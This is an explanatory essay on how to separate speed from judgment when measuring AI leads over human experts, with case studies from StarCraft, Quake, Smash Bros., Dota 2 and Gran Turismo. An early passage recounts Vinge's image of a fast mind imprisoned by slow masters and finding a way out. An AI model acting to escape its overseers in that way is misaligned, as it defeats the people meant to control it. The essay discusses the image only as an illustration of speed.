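# Speed versus judgment in superhuman AI performance, and what the split implies for headroom above human experts

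## What is the difference between acting faster and deciding better, and how can the two be measured apart?

AI systems can outperform human experts by acting faster or by deciding better. A trading program that detects a mispriced share and sends its order a thousandth of a second later will beat a human trader who makes the same decision to buy at the same price, because the share is gone before the human can place an order. A chess program that beats a grandmaster when both sides have hours on the clock wins by choosing stronger moves, so moving the pieces faster would not help the grandmaster.

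Most real leads combine speed and judgment, and the mix matters for forecasting because the two advantages run out at different points. Once a trading order reliably arrives first, sending it even faster earns nothing more, while better decisions keep improving results until there are no better ones to find.

*Execution bandwidth* is how much a system can do per unit of time. It covers reaction speed, rate of action, precision of control and the number of copies that can run at once. Precision is included because a click that misses its target is a wasted action. The usual measure of reaction speed is *latency*, the delay between an event and the response to it. *Judgment* is the quality of the choices made, given the same information and the same chances to act. *Thinking compute*, the computation a system uses to choose an action, could be classed as either, and chess and Go are the best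 test cases for deciding which.

*Headroom* is the gap between how well the best human experts perform a task and the best performance achievable. A machine's current lead over those experts is the part of the headroom it has already used. Where outcomes are partly random, headroom is limited by *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible decision-maker would make. For example, nobody can predict fair coin flips correctly more than half the time on average, regardless of speed.

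### Older versions of the distinction

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. Vinge called an ordinary human mind running faster "weak superhumanity" and held that "strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running very fast, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

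One objection to the dog example is that a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that picks better chess moves than the person does. At unlimited speed, then, the distinction between acting faster and deciding better starts to break down. But the person would need an absurd amount of time, and somebody would have to supply the program, which is the source of the judgment.

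In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, also requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a human mind.

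Bostrom's speed and collective forms both count as execution bandwidth here, but they are poor substitutes for each other. In the reading guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Copies help when a task splits into parts, but they have to communicate. *Infrathon* (2026) provides some measurements of this from a benchmark on which AI agents optimise the software infrastructure that AI runs on. With total GPU-hours held equal, one long run beat the best of two or four shorter independent runs in nine of twelve comparisons, although on the benchmark's "operator" tasks the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. A high rate of action did not guarantee a good result. On one task, the model GLM took 1,715 actions and ended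 with code running at 118 trillion operations per second, while Qwen took 884 and reached 296 trillion.

Writing about computer security, Bruce Schneier (2018) made a similar division in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, crediting computers with speed, scale and scope, and humans with thinking and reasoning. In *Where AI Provides Value*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) list the same three dimensions as ways AI can beat people and add a fourth, sophistication, which is the ability to take more factors into account than a human can, as in chess and protein folding. Speed and scale (doing in millions of places what a person does in one) are bandwidth, while sophistication is a kind of judgment. Scope, meaning competence across more fields than any one person covers, fits neither category well, but it can mostly be ignored when comparing performance on a single task.

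Two of their remarks suggest that speed and judgment are hard to separate cleanly. The first is that, with a given amount of computing power, more scale generally means less sophistication, so designers have to trade one for the other. The second is that speed can change the task itself. They describe high-frequency trading as a fundamentally different kind of trading, with strategies that did not exist before. If that is right, the question of how well a human trader would do at machine speed is partly about a job no human trader has ever had.

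Recent proposals for measuring general AI treat speed differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a tenth of the total score to speed, split across ten small tests such as simple reaction time. A system earns each point by matching the average well-educated adult. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) leave response speed out of their ten cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network, but they want evaluators to measure it across all ten. Reporting speed separately is more useful here, because a faster chip would raise a combined score without changing any of the system's choices.

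### Splitting a lead into parts

An analyst can treat performance as a function of judgment and bandwidth, each set to a human or a machine value, which gives four combinations. The machine's lead is the difference in performance between the all-machine and all-human combinations. The analyst can try to divide that lead between judgment and bandwidth by changing one input at a time.

Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected scores against each other. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%, and one with a 500-point lead about 95%.

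| | Human speed | Machine speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgment** | 0 | 200 |
| **Machine judgment** | 100 | 500 |

The share of the machine's lead attributed to judgment depends on whether judgment or speed is added first. If the machine's judgment replaces the human's first, the rating rises from 0 to 100, and adding the machine's speed then raises it to 500. Judgment accounts for 100 points, a fifth of the lead, and speed for the other 400. If the machine's speed is added first, the rating rises from 0 to 200, and adding its judgment then raises it to 500. Judgment now accounts for 300 points, three fifths of the lead, even though the players are the same.

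The reason is that speed and judgment interact. Better judgment alone adds 100 points and machine speed alone adds 200, but together they add 500. The extra 200 points appear only when both improvements are present, because a player who can carry out more decisions gets more use out of good ones. Those points can't be credited to either improvement alone, so there may be no single answer to how much of the lead is due to speed.

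One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. Judgment then gets (100 + 300) / 2 = 200 points and speed gets (400 + 200) / 2 = 300. This average is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), written for bank forecasting exercises, explains that the shares from any single order add up exactly to the full gap, but the way they divide the interaction depends on which order the analyst picked. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) gives four conditions, and only the Shapley value meets all four. The shares must sum to the whole. Factors that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a factor that never contributes must get nothing. When two measures are added together, each factor's share must equal the sum of its shares under the two measures.

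AI researchers have already used the method on a related problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) divided improvements in image classification among better algorithms, more computing power and more data, using Shapley values because the underlying model was nonlinear. It attributed between 25% and 71% of the improvement to algorithms, depending on which older and newer systems it compared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly found that some algorithmic improvements in language models help far more at large scale than at small scale, so the measured rate of progress depends on the scale and the reference algorithm.

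However, the Shapley value gives speed half of the 200-point interaction because its symmetry axiom requires an equal split, not because anyone measured that share. Narrower questions have definite answers. If the machine were slowed to human speed, it would keep 100 points of its lead. If a human could act at machine speed, they would gain 200 points. A forecaster usually wants one of these two figures and would do better to ask for it specifically.

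The size of the interaction also depends on the units. As expected scores against the ordinary human, the four ratings become 50%, 64%, 76% and 95%. On this scale, judgment alone adds 14 percentage points, speed alone adds 26, and both together add about 45. The interaction is then about a tenth of the lead instead of two fifths, although the players and games are the same.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a factory conveyor on which each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after passing a camera. If no decision has arrived by then, the part goes through by default. The paper compares a learned decision program with an exact rule-based one, with and without added delay. When decisions arrived on time, the cost per part, in the simulator's units, was 0.03 for the exact program and about 0.87 for the learned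 one. When decisions arrived late, the cost was 7.52 for both, because every part went through. Better judgment therefore reduced the cost by about 0.84 per part, but only when the system met the deadline.

Bandwidth also combines reaction speed, action rate, precision and number of copies. Treating these separately and including judgment gives five factors, with 32 combinations to measure and 120 orders to average over. One of the most interesting combinations, human judgment at machine speed, can only be studied indirectly because no person reacts in a millisecond.

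### Four designs and their weaknesses

A *handicap test* holds a machine to human speed, or gives humans more time, and measures how much of the machine's lead remains. The most common form slows the machine. Shin and colleagues ran a clear example, although both of their players were programs. In ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*, a scripted "teacher" that reads the enemies' exact coordinates hit 95.5% of its shots. A small learned program, trained to imitate the teacher, hit 80.0%. To separate the effect of delay from that of poorer decisions, Shin and colleagues also tested a slowed teacher, which had to wait for a reply from the learned program's server before every decision and then discard the reply. It hit 86.8%. Delay therefore accounted for 8.7 percentage points of the gap, and poorer decisions (together with a coarser description of the scene) for 6.8.

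When the experiment was repeated on a computer that almost never skipped a tick of the game's clock, the loss from delay disappeared, but the loss from poorer decisions was still 5.6 points. So the original loss from delay depended on the computer as well as the program. Any figure for the share due to speed should be reported with the computer used.

Shortcuts can distort these measurements. Evaluators often convert each delay into a whole number of game ticks instead of using a real clock. That method predicted that the learned program would hit 98.6% of its shots, but it hit 83.8% in live play on the same games. A cap on actions per minute also leaves reaction time and precision unrestricted, as the arguments over speed limits in StarCraft showed. And a machine that is first handicapped during the test has had no chance to adapt. Shin and colleagues note that a policy that anticipated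 its own delay could beat their slowed teacher, in which case the test overstates how much speed contributes.

Another way to separate the two is to have the same coder carry out every participant's decisions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this method to compare human experts and AI models at designing machine-learning experiments, without rewarding whoever writes code fastest. Participants described their experiments in words, and one fixed AI coder implemented them, with no information about whether the instructions came from a human or a model. Each attempt had a single GPU, 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of clock time. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

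This is about as direct a measurement of judgment as anyone has made in this field, but thinking compute was unequal because the budget did not count the model's own reasoning, and a model can write a lot of it in 120 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn pushed an earlier model, Opus 5.0, to think more between experiments, its compute efficiency rose by an estimated factor of 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no effect.

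**One way to separate speed from judgment is to give humans more time.** If a machine does ten hours of human work in one hour, the human gets ten. This is the closest available substitute for human judgment at machine speed, and it has changed the apparent winner more than once. The best-known case is RE-Bench, a 2024 set of research-engineering tasks by Wijk and colleagues. AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the best agents when both had 32, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary. On PaperBench (2025), where the task is to replicate published AI research, OpenAI's o1 led in the early hours, but the humans were ahead after 24. Those models are long out of date, and on TasteVal a current model is ahead of the experts with a time limit of days, but the point about method still holds. Human scores on PaperBench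 rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still digesting the paper, so an early comparison may have measured reading speed as much as research ability.

Psychologists would recognise this as a move towards a "power test", which has no effective time limit. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2018) cites Thurstone's old definition of a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of doing the task in infinite time. Tijmstra and Bolsinova expect performance to level off as people slow down, so enough extra time should show roughly the limit of a person's judgment.

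The weakness is that giving people more time is different from making them faster. Ten more hours help a chess player or a programmer, but not a trader whose price has moved, unless someone can pause the market. Extra time also lets people think more as well as do more, so it can improve the judgment it was supposed to hold fixed. And people get tired, or sleep on a problem and come back with a better idea, while an accelerated human mind might not do either on the same schedule.

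Comparing each of a player's decisions with what a strong reference would have done in the same situation measures judgment separately from speed. Shin and colleagues prove that these comparisons can bound the total loss from poorer choices. If a game lasts *H* steps, the player disagrees with the reference on a fraction *ε* of them, and the worst possible disagreement loses *Δ*, then the total loss is at most *H* × *ε* × *Δ*.

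That maximum is not an estimate, though. Retraining cut the program's disagreement with the teacher from 22.7% of decisions to 14.9%, and its accuracy improved. But across games, the rate of disagreement correlated only weakly with how much the program lost (0.24 before retraining and 0.19 after). Most mistakes lose little and a few lose a great deal, so counting them is a crude measure. Weighting each mistake by how much it loses is better, but requires a trustworthy value for every move the player might have made instead.

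The result also depends on whose games the graded positions come from. The learned program agreed with the teacher 98.4% of the time on positions from the teacher's games, but only 88.8% of the time on positions from its own games, which its errors had helped to produce. The grader also has to be good, and one better than the program gets harder to find as the program improves. In another *Doom* scene, the scripted teacher played poorly and the learned program outscored it, so some of the disagreements counted as errors there must have been improvements.

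A **speed-strength curve** plots performance against allowed speed or thinking compute, with everything else fixed. It provides more information than the other designs, since a handicap test measures only two points on the curve. Researchers have long studied this relationship in animals and people. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews work on insects, rodents and primates in which faster decisions tend to be less accurate. The curves are worth drawing because they can cross. Tijmstra and Bolsinova illustrate this with three imaginary test-takers whose ranking changes with the pace of the test, and *Infrathon* provides a real example. After a quarter of the budget was used, OpenAI's Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 on the benchmark's ranking score. At the halfway mark, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and it stayed ahead.

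The evaluation group METR (2026) wants to turn such a crossing into a standard measure called the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which humans are more cost-effective than AI agents. It illustrates this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham (2026) explains in *Expenditure on Agents* that we should expect a crossing because agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than humans or to fail at it altogether, so spending more on them soon stops helping.

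Spending, however, buys copies, thinking and running time at once, so a curve plotted against money cannot show which of them improved the results. The agent must also be the same at every point on the curve. Comparing fast people with slow people does not work because, as Tijmstra and Bolsinova point out, able people may also choose to work faster. Speed and ability then rise together across the group, even though each person does worse when hurrying.

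Even a good curve of score against computing can be read in two ways, and Jaffe and Sherburn used both. When they measured how much less computing a model needs to match a given score, they found AI judgment doubling every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When they measured how much better the final score is, they found a doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Flattening curves could produce both results from the same runs, because once extra computing adds little, matching a slightly better score takes much more of it.

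### Better than whom, and in how much time?

All four designs need a human baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term that could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or the collective ability of humanity. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education, and reporting the percentage it outperforms. That suits a measure of general intelligence but is of little use for estimating headroom, which is measured from the best experts.

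The size of any lead over "the best expert" also depends on how many experts attempted the task, because the best of two attempts is easier to beat than the best of twenty. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and kept the best attempt on each.

If the question is about judgment, a lone expert is also the wrong comparison for a machine that runs as a thousand copies. The copies let the machine do more work in parallel, and using a team of experts reduces that advantage. Teams are slow to coordinate. That delay can fairly count against them when measuring who gets the job done, but it distorts a comparison of who chooses better.

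The comparison also depends on what software the human experts can use. Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit human-computer teams, to see whether they could beat either partner alone. The people who took RE-Bench had access to AI tools, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that this may have made their scores too high. TasteVal's experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Burnell and colleagues ask for people and machines to have the same external tools, but they also want to test an AI system together with its built-in tools, which they admit resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Experts without software are the right comparison for a claim about human judgment, but a claim about what AI would add to a trading desk or a security team calls for experts with their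 usual software, since everyone there works with it.

The time allowed needs stating for the same reason. Tijmstra and Bolsinova argue that a test only ever measures ability *at a given speed*, and that changing the speed can change who scores highest. The RE-Bench agents were superhuman at research engineering at two hours but not at 32. Money can be the binding limit too. An average Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal cost $282 and an average expert attempt $9,123, so the model won on equal computing while spending about a thirtieth as much. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, developers should publish the number of human participants, the time they were allowed, the time they actually took and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Instead of "superhuman", a claim that met this standard might read "better than the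 best of two or more experts working without AI help, on 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of clock time, with no limit on the model's own thinking".

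## How much of AI's success in real-time games came from speed?

A real-time game carries on while a player is thinking, so a machine can win by reacting sooner, issuing more commands or aiming more accurately, as well as by choosing better. Between 2017 and 2022, AI systems beat leading human players at Super Smash Bros. Melee, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo. Critics often replied that the machine had simply been quicker, and they were probably right about some of those wins. But when researchers gave their agents a human-like reaction delay in Quake III Arena, a shooting game, experienced human players still won fewer than a third of their games.

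### The dispute over AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies of individual units. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, TLO and MaNa, and won all ten. TLO played a faction he did not specialise in, but MaNa, the higher-ranked player, played his usual one.

AlphaStar looked slower than MaNa in actions per minute, the usual measure of a StarCraft player's speed. In their second game it averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270, and over five seconds it peaked at a rate of 495 to his 615. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units with hotkeys, mostly without giving them orders. But AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably won it the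 game, as it pulled units out of danger and concentrated fire on the weakest enemies.

Korzekwa then went through 15 replays of professional matches, seeking out players known for speed. Outside combat they often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute, partly because holding down a key repeats a command. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350. Some bursts were faster, but those mixed fighting with routine orders at the base, and Korzekwa could not confirm that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat alone. One professional seems to have won without going above 215. AlphaStar never beat MaNa with a combat peak much below 500, and six times it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds without a misplaced click.

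Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but warned that the question was harder than many critics thought. The count is imprecise because Korzekwa judged by eye which stretches were combat, and the replay software misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the bins are five seconds wide. The analysis shows that AlphaStar had a large speed advantage, but not that it would have lost without one, and nobody replayed the December games at human speed to find out.

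DeepMind's next version of AlphaStar, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), came closer to doing so. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It had to move a camera around the map as a human does, and each camera movement counted as an action. It acted about 110 milliseconds after an observation. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice unexpected events.

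The action limit is looser than it sounds. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action can combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. On the scale that players use, the cap allowed bursts of up to 792 actions a minute, well above what Korzekwa saw humans do in combat. In practice, AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions a minute, depending on the faction, slightly more than the human players' 165 to 205, but its highest bursts were well below theirs. In several games that players believed they had played against the new version, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions a minute, outside combat. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, thought the agent's control was excellent but within what a human could in theory achieve.

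Under these limits AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European server and ranked above 99.8% of active players, but still below the best. Its three agents, one for each faction, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, while TLO's was 6,336. TLO could expect to win about 54% of games against the strongest agent and 81% against the weakest, according to the formula that Blizzard, the game's publisher, uses to predict results from ratings.

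The faster version won all ten games against two professionals, while the slower version was rated below one of them. Too much else changed between the versions to attribute the difference to speed. The December agents played one faction on one map and could see the whole map at once. The later agents played all three factions on four maps through a camera. TLO's rating also reflects his usual play, not games with an unfamiliar faction.

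### Changing only the action limit

In a more controlled experiment, Vinyals and colleagues also trained StarCraft agents under seven different limits on the rate of action and measured how strength varied with speed. To save computing, they used one map, one faction and a shorter training run than for the full AlphaStar. They calculated each Elo rating from 11,000 complete games.

| Action limit, relative to AlphaStar's normal limit | Elo |
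|---|---|
| 0% (no actions) | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

An agent with a tenth of the normal allowance was 395 points weaker than one with the normal allowance, but going from half the allowance to all of it added only 4 points. Above the normal allowance, agents became weaker. The agent with no limit finished 148 points below the agent with the normal one. Under the paper's rating formula, which is flatter than the chess one, that gap means losing around 60% of games.

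Vinyals and colleagues had not expected this drop. They suggest that an agent with no speed limit focuses during training on the fine control of units in battle and learns a narrower range of strategies. That seems plausible, because an agent with no limit could have done everything the limited agent did. The drop must therefore come from what the agents learned, and a longer or better-designed training run might have turned the extra speed into an advantage.

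A bigger problem with applying the curve to humans is that all the opponents were other programs, most of them earlier AlphaStar agents or agents trained to follow particular strategies. Unlike a human, a program can answer a burst of precise attacks with a burst of its own. High speed may therefore be worth much more against people than the table indicates, and the games against MaNa suggest that it is.

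In another comparison from the same work, the limits on how fast AlphaStar could act stayed fixed while its skill improved. A version trained only to imitate human replays ranked above 84% of players. After 44 days of practice against other agents, it ranked above 99.8%, and its average rating had risen from 3,699 to about 6,050. Some of that gain may have come from handling units more neatly, but the agent evidently covered much of the range of human ability by making better use of the same number of actions.

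### Adding a delay

Capping the rate of action doesn't limit reaction time, which is the more obvious advantage in a shooting game. In Quake III's capture the flag mode, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base within five minutes. Players can also shoot opponents to "tag" them and send them back to their starting point. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that saw the game as a stream of images and acted through a simulated game controller.

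These agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. But humans saw a sharper picture and could turn in finer increments, which may be why 17% of their successful tags were at long range, compared with only 0.5% of the agents'.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much shooting mattered by making trained agents miss more often, without retraining them, in games against the built-in computer opponents. With roughly human accuracy, the agents won less often than before but still more often than humans did against the same opponents. Their average margin in flags, however, was about the same as the humans'. Accuracy therefore accounted for a good part of the agents' winning margin, even if it did not decide most games. Slowing their successful shots to an average of 375 milliseconds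 did not change their win rate, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%. Humans took 627 milliseconds by the same measure, so this test did not slow the agents to human speed.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, tested the effect of slower reactions by training new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, a lag comparable with the reaction times reported for video game players. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents made about as many tags as the humans but picked up, captured and recovered more flags, so they were no longer winning by outshooting their opponents.

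This is the best evidence from these games that something other than fast reactions produced a large lead. The agents had learned to play with the delay, and the tagging counts give an independent check that it removed their reaction-speed advantage. The remaining lead must have come from things like knowing where to go, when to defend and how to work with a teammate, although better aim could still have contributed.

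The humans were not the best in the world, however. The 2018 study recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and called the top fifth (eight people) "strong". The most serious opponents were two professional games testers, whose job was to look for weaknesses. They won 25% of their games against the original agents after twelve hours of practice, on maps that changed from game to game, and 30% against the delayed agents. If conditions were otherwise the same, the quarter-second delay raised the testers' win rate by about five percentage points.

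The testers also played on a single complicated map that stayed the same, and after six hours they had worked out a method that consistently beat the original agents, even though those agents had their full advantage in reaction time and accuracy. The testers mapped the routes the agents usually took and kept each other informed so that they could carry the flag around the agents. The method stopped working once the maps began changing again.

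Delay hurt agents much more in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that updates 60 times a second. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced agents that reacted in 33 milliseconds, while people take more than 200, and named this speed advantage as the main criticism of their success. Agents trained with two or four frames of delay, up to about 67 milliseconds, were still fairly strong. Their performance dropped sharply at six to ten frames, or about 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still faster than any human can react.

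Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, tried to find out why. They held each action in a queue before passing it to the game, so the agent always acted on outdated information. A character can be in any of more than three hundred states, such as jumping or recovering from a blow, and the right action depends on the state when the action arrives. So they gave some agents a model that predicted the game's state at that moment. They compared this with the way people catch a ball, which also requires the brain to predict slightly ahead of what the eyes see.

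They tested the agent against Professor Pro, the top player in Britain and 41st in the world. At a 200-millisecond delay, the agent lost all six games without prediction, but won three and lost five with prediction and less than half as many days of training. At 233 milliseconds, it won two and lost five. These samples are tiny, but the results fit the warning from Shin and colleagues that a delay test can overstate the contribution of speed when the agent does not anticipate its own delay. Prediction is a matter of judgment, and here it seems to have recovered some of the performance lost to the delay.

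Prediction also takes time to compute. When Firoiu and colleagues tried to extend it to a delay of 300 milliseconds, the agent could no longer keep up with the game and could not play against people. More computation can improve a slow player's choices but also delay them further. A large language model that needed several seconds to reason before each move would face the same trade-off, but because it would be slower than its human opponent, its moves would have to be enough better to make up for the delay.

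### Dota 2 and the same reactions with better play

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played all five positions with copies of one neural network, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), who describe the system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, slowed it down partly to save computing and partly to bring its reaction time closer to a human's. The program observed the game every fourth frame and chose its action while the next four frames ran, so it reacted to an unexpected event after 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average.

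People react to a simple visual signal in about 250 milliseconds in the laboratory. Berner and colleagues thought people probably react more slowly during a Dota game, which would make the program's advantage larger than 33 milliseconds. The match also wasn't quite the full game. Both sides chose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117, the designers left out some items, and hand-written rules handled a few tasks, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment.

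OG never played against a slower version of OpenAI Five, so the match cannot tell us how much the remaining speed advantage was worth. The program later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, which tells us no more about the cause. (In 3,140 of those wins the human team quit before the end.)

A second training run by Berner and colleagues is more informative. They trained a new agent from scratch, using the final version of the game and of the network. It reacted no faster than OpenAI Five and acted no more often, yet it won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions, and it was still improving when they stopped. This shows that a champion-level program could still improve a lot without getting faster. It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to games against people, since an agent can be very good at beating a similar agent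 without being as good against a different kind of opponent.

OpenAI Five moved its heroes between areas of the map far more often than people do, and used its resources more readily instead of saving them for a better chance. It was also unusually good at telling when a badly wounded hero could still risk an attack. The first two habits look like differences in strategy, but the third could reflect either better judgment or the benefit of knowing every relevant number exactly and reacting in time if the attack went wrong.

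### Gran Turismo: quick laps and good racing

Gran Turismo is a realistic driving simulator. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained Sophy, an agent that drives the same cars as human players, with no extra power or grip. Sophy can learn more exactly than a person when to brake, though it can't brake any harder. In solo time trials in July 2021, it was faster than three of the world's top players, by 1.5 seconds on the first track, 0.2 on the second and 1.8 on the third. As a share of the human's lap time, the gap was largest on the first track, at 1.4%.

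Sophy sent commands ten times a second, which Wurman and colleagues argued gave it no particular advantage over professional players. A referee quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File* replied that how often a player acts is different from how quickly it reacts. An agent that acts only ten times a second can still respond to the current situation, whereas the referee put the fastest human reactions at about 250 milliseconds, or two and a half of Sophy's steps. Another referee, who works on real self-driving race cars, agreed that sending commands more than ten times a second would bring no benefit, because the car's mechanics smooth out anything faster. But this referee thought Sophy should be expected to beat humans anyway, because it knew its exact position and speed, responded instantly and carried out its commands without error, while human drivers have to estimate their position and speed,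 react after a delay and make small errors in control.

Reaction time may matter less in a solo lap than these figures suggest, because the driver knows every corner in advance and can plan when to brake. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a comparison of human drivers with an autonomous racing system, notes that drivers may respond faster on a track they know. It also cites a test in which elite racing drivers pressed a button about 330 milliseconds after a visual signal, compared with about 370 for other people. That 40-millisecond difference is unlikely to be the main thing that makes someone an elite driver.

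Races against other cars provide better evidence about judgment, because Sophy lost the first set. At the July event where it had beaten the time-trial drivers, four Sophy cars also raced four of the world's best players, who won 86 to 70 on points. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), Sophy came first in two of the three races, but the last race exposed serious weaknesses in its tactics when driving among several cars at high speed. In October, an improved Sophy faced the same drivers on the same tracks in the same cars. Sophy cars took the top two places in every race, and the Sophy team won 104 to 52.

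In July, Sophy was faster around an empty track but did not win, so the team set out to improve its tactics. Wurman and colleagues had it practise particular situations, such as following closely behind another car to reduce air resistance and then overtaking, and it raced worse without this practice. The October version also had a larger neural network, so its basic driving may have improved as well. One of the Nature referees suspected that much of its success still came from its pace, because on two of the three tracks a car that much faster needs to get in front only once. The referee also pointed to a race in which three Sophy cars fought each other for position and fell behind the leaders, where an experienced driver would have stayed in line and waited for a better chance. Wurman and colleagues also described the agent as lacking in strategy.

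Sophy has since become a permanent opponent in Gran Turismo 7, where it can drive more than 500 cars. Sony AI has also used Sophy's training methods in Ace, a table tennis robot that must handle the delays and errors of real cameras and motors.

### Precision and a wider view

Limiting an AI's actions per minute or adding a quarter-second delay leaves at least two other advantages in place, one of which is precision. In StarCraft, AlphaStar's actions land exactly on target, while some of a human's are misclicks or corrections, so AlphaStar can accomplish more with the same number of actions.

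In racing, precision can matter more over many laps than over one. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared an earlier agent with the best laps by human players. On one track, the agent's best lap was only 0.15 seconds faster than the human record. But over ten consecutive laps, its times had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, compared with 480 milliseconds for a driver in the top 1%. A person who can almost match the agent once cannot do it on every lap, so the agent would have a much bigger lead in a long race than single laps suggest. Wurman and colleagues found the same with Sophy, whose average lap on the track where humans came closest to it was about as fast as the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players.

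It is hard to say whether precision counts as speed or judgment. A driver who knows the perfect braking point but misses it by a few metres has made the right choice and carried it out badly. But poor precision also changes which choices are good, because a driver who cannot brake at the same place every time is right to leave a safety margin, and that makes even the planned lap slower.

AI's other advantage is seeing more at once. A StarCraft player sees one screenful of the map at a time and spends actions moving the view. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for what the game also hides from human players. A version with a camera lost to MaNa in January 2019. Korzekwa noted that this version had only half as much training as the agents that had beaten MaNa, and that MaNa had found a way to make it mismanage its army, so the camera may not have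 caused the loss. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect more directly with agents trained only on human replays. Agents with a camera won 87% of games against the game's strongest standard computer opponent, compared with 96% for agents without one.

OpenAI Five also had an advantage in gathering information. At every step it received everything its team was entitled to see, about 16,000 values, while human players have to click around the map and open menus to find the same things. Berner and colleagues did not think this biased the comparison much, but they did not test that by restricting the program's view. Five human teammates watching different areas would get some of the same benefit, but only by talking to each other.

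Researchers have removed the AI's information advantage in Gran Turismo. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) replaced Sophy's exact knowledge of the track with camera images and measurements from the car itself. It defined "superhuman" as a lap faster than the best of more than 130,000 human laps in each setting. A 2025 successor raced in traffic, and Sony AI reports that it consistently finished first after starting at the back of a field of 20. On a Tokyo track it did better than the original Sophy, which knew the exact position of every other car but treated each one as a point, while the successor's camera showed which way the other cars were facing.

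## In chess and Go, is fast calculation a form of judgment?

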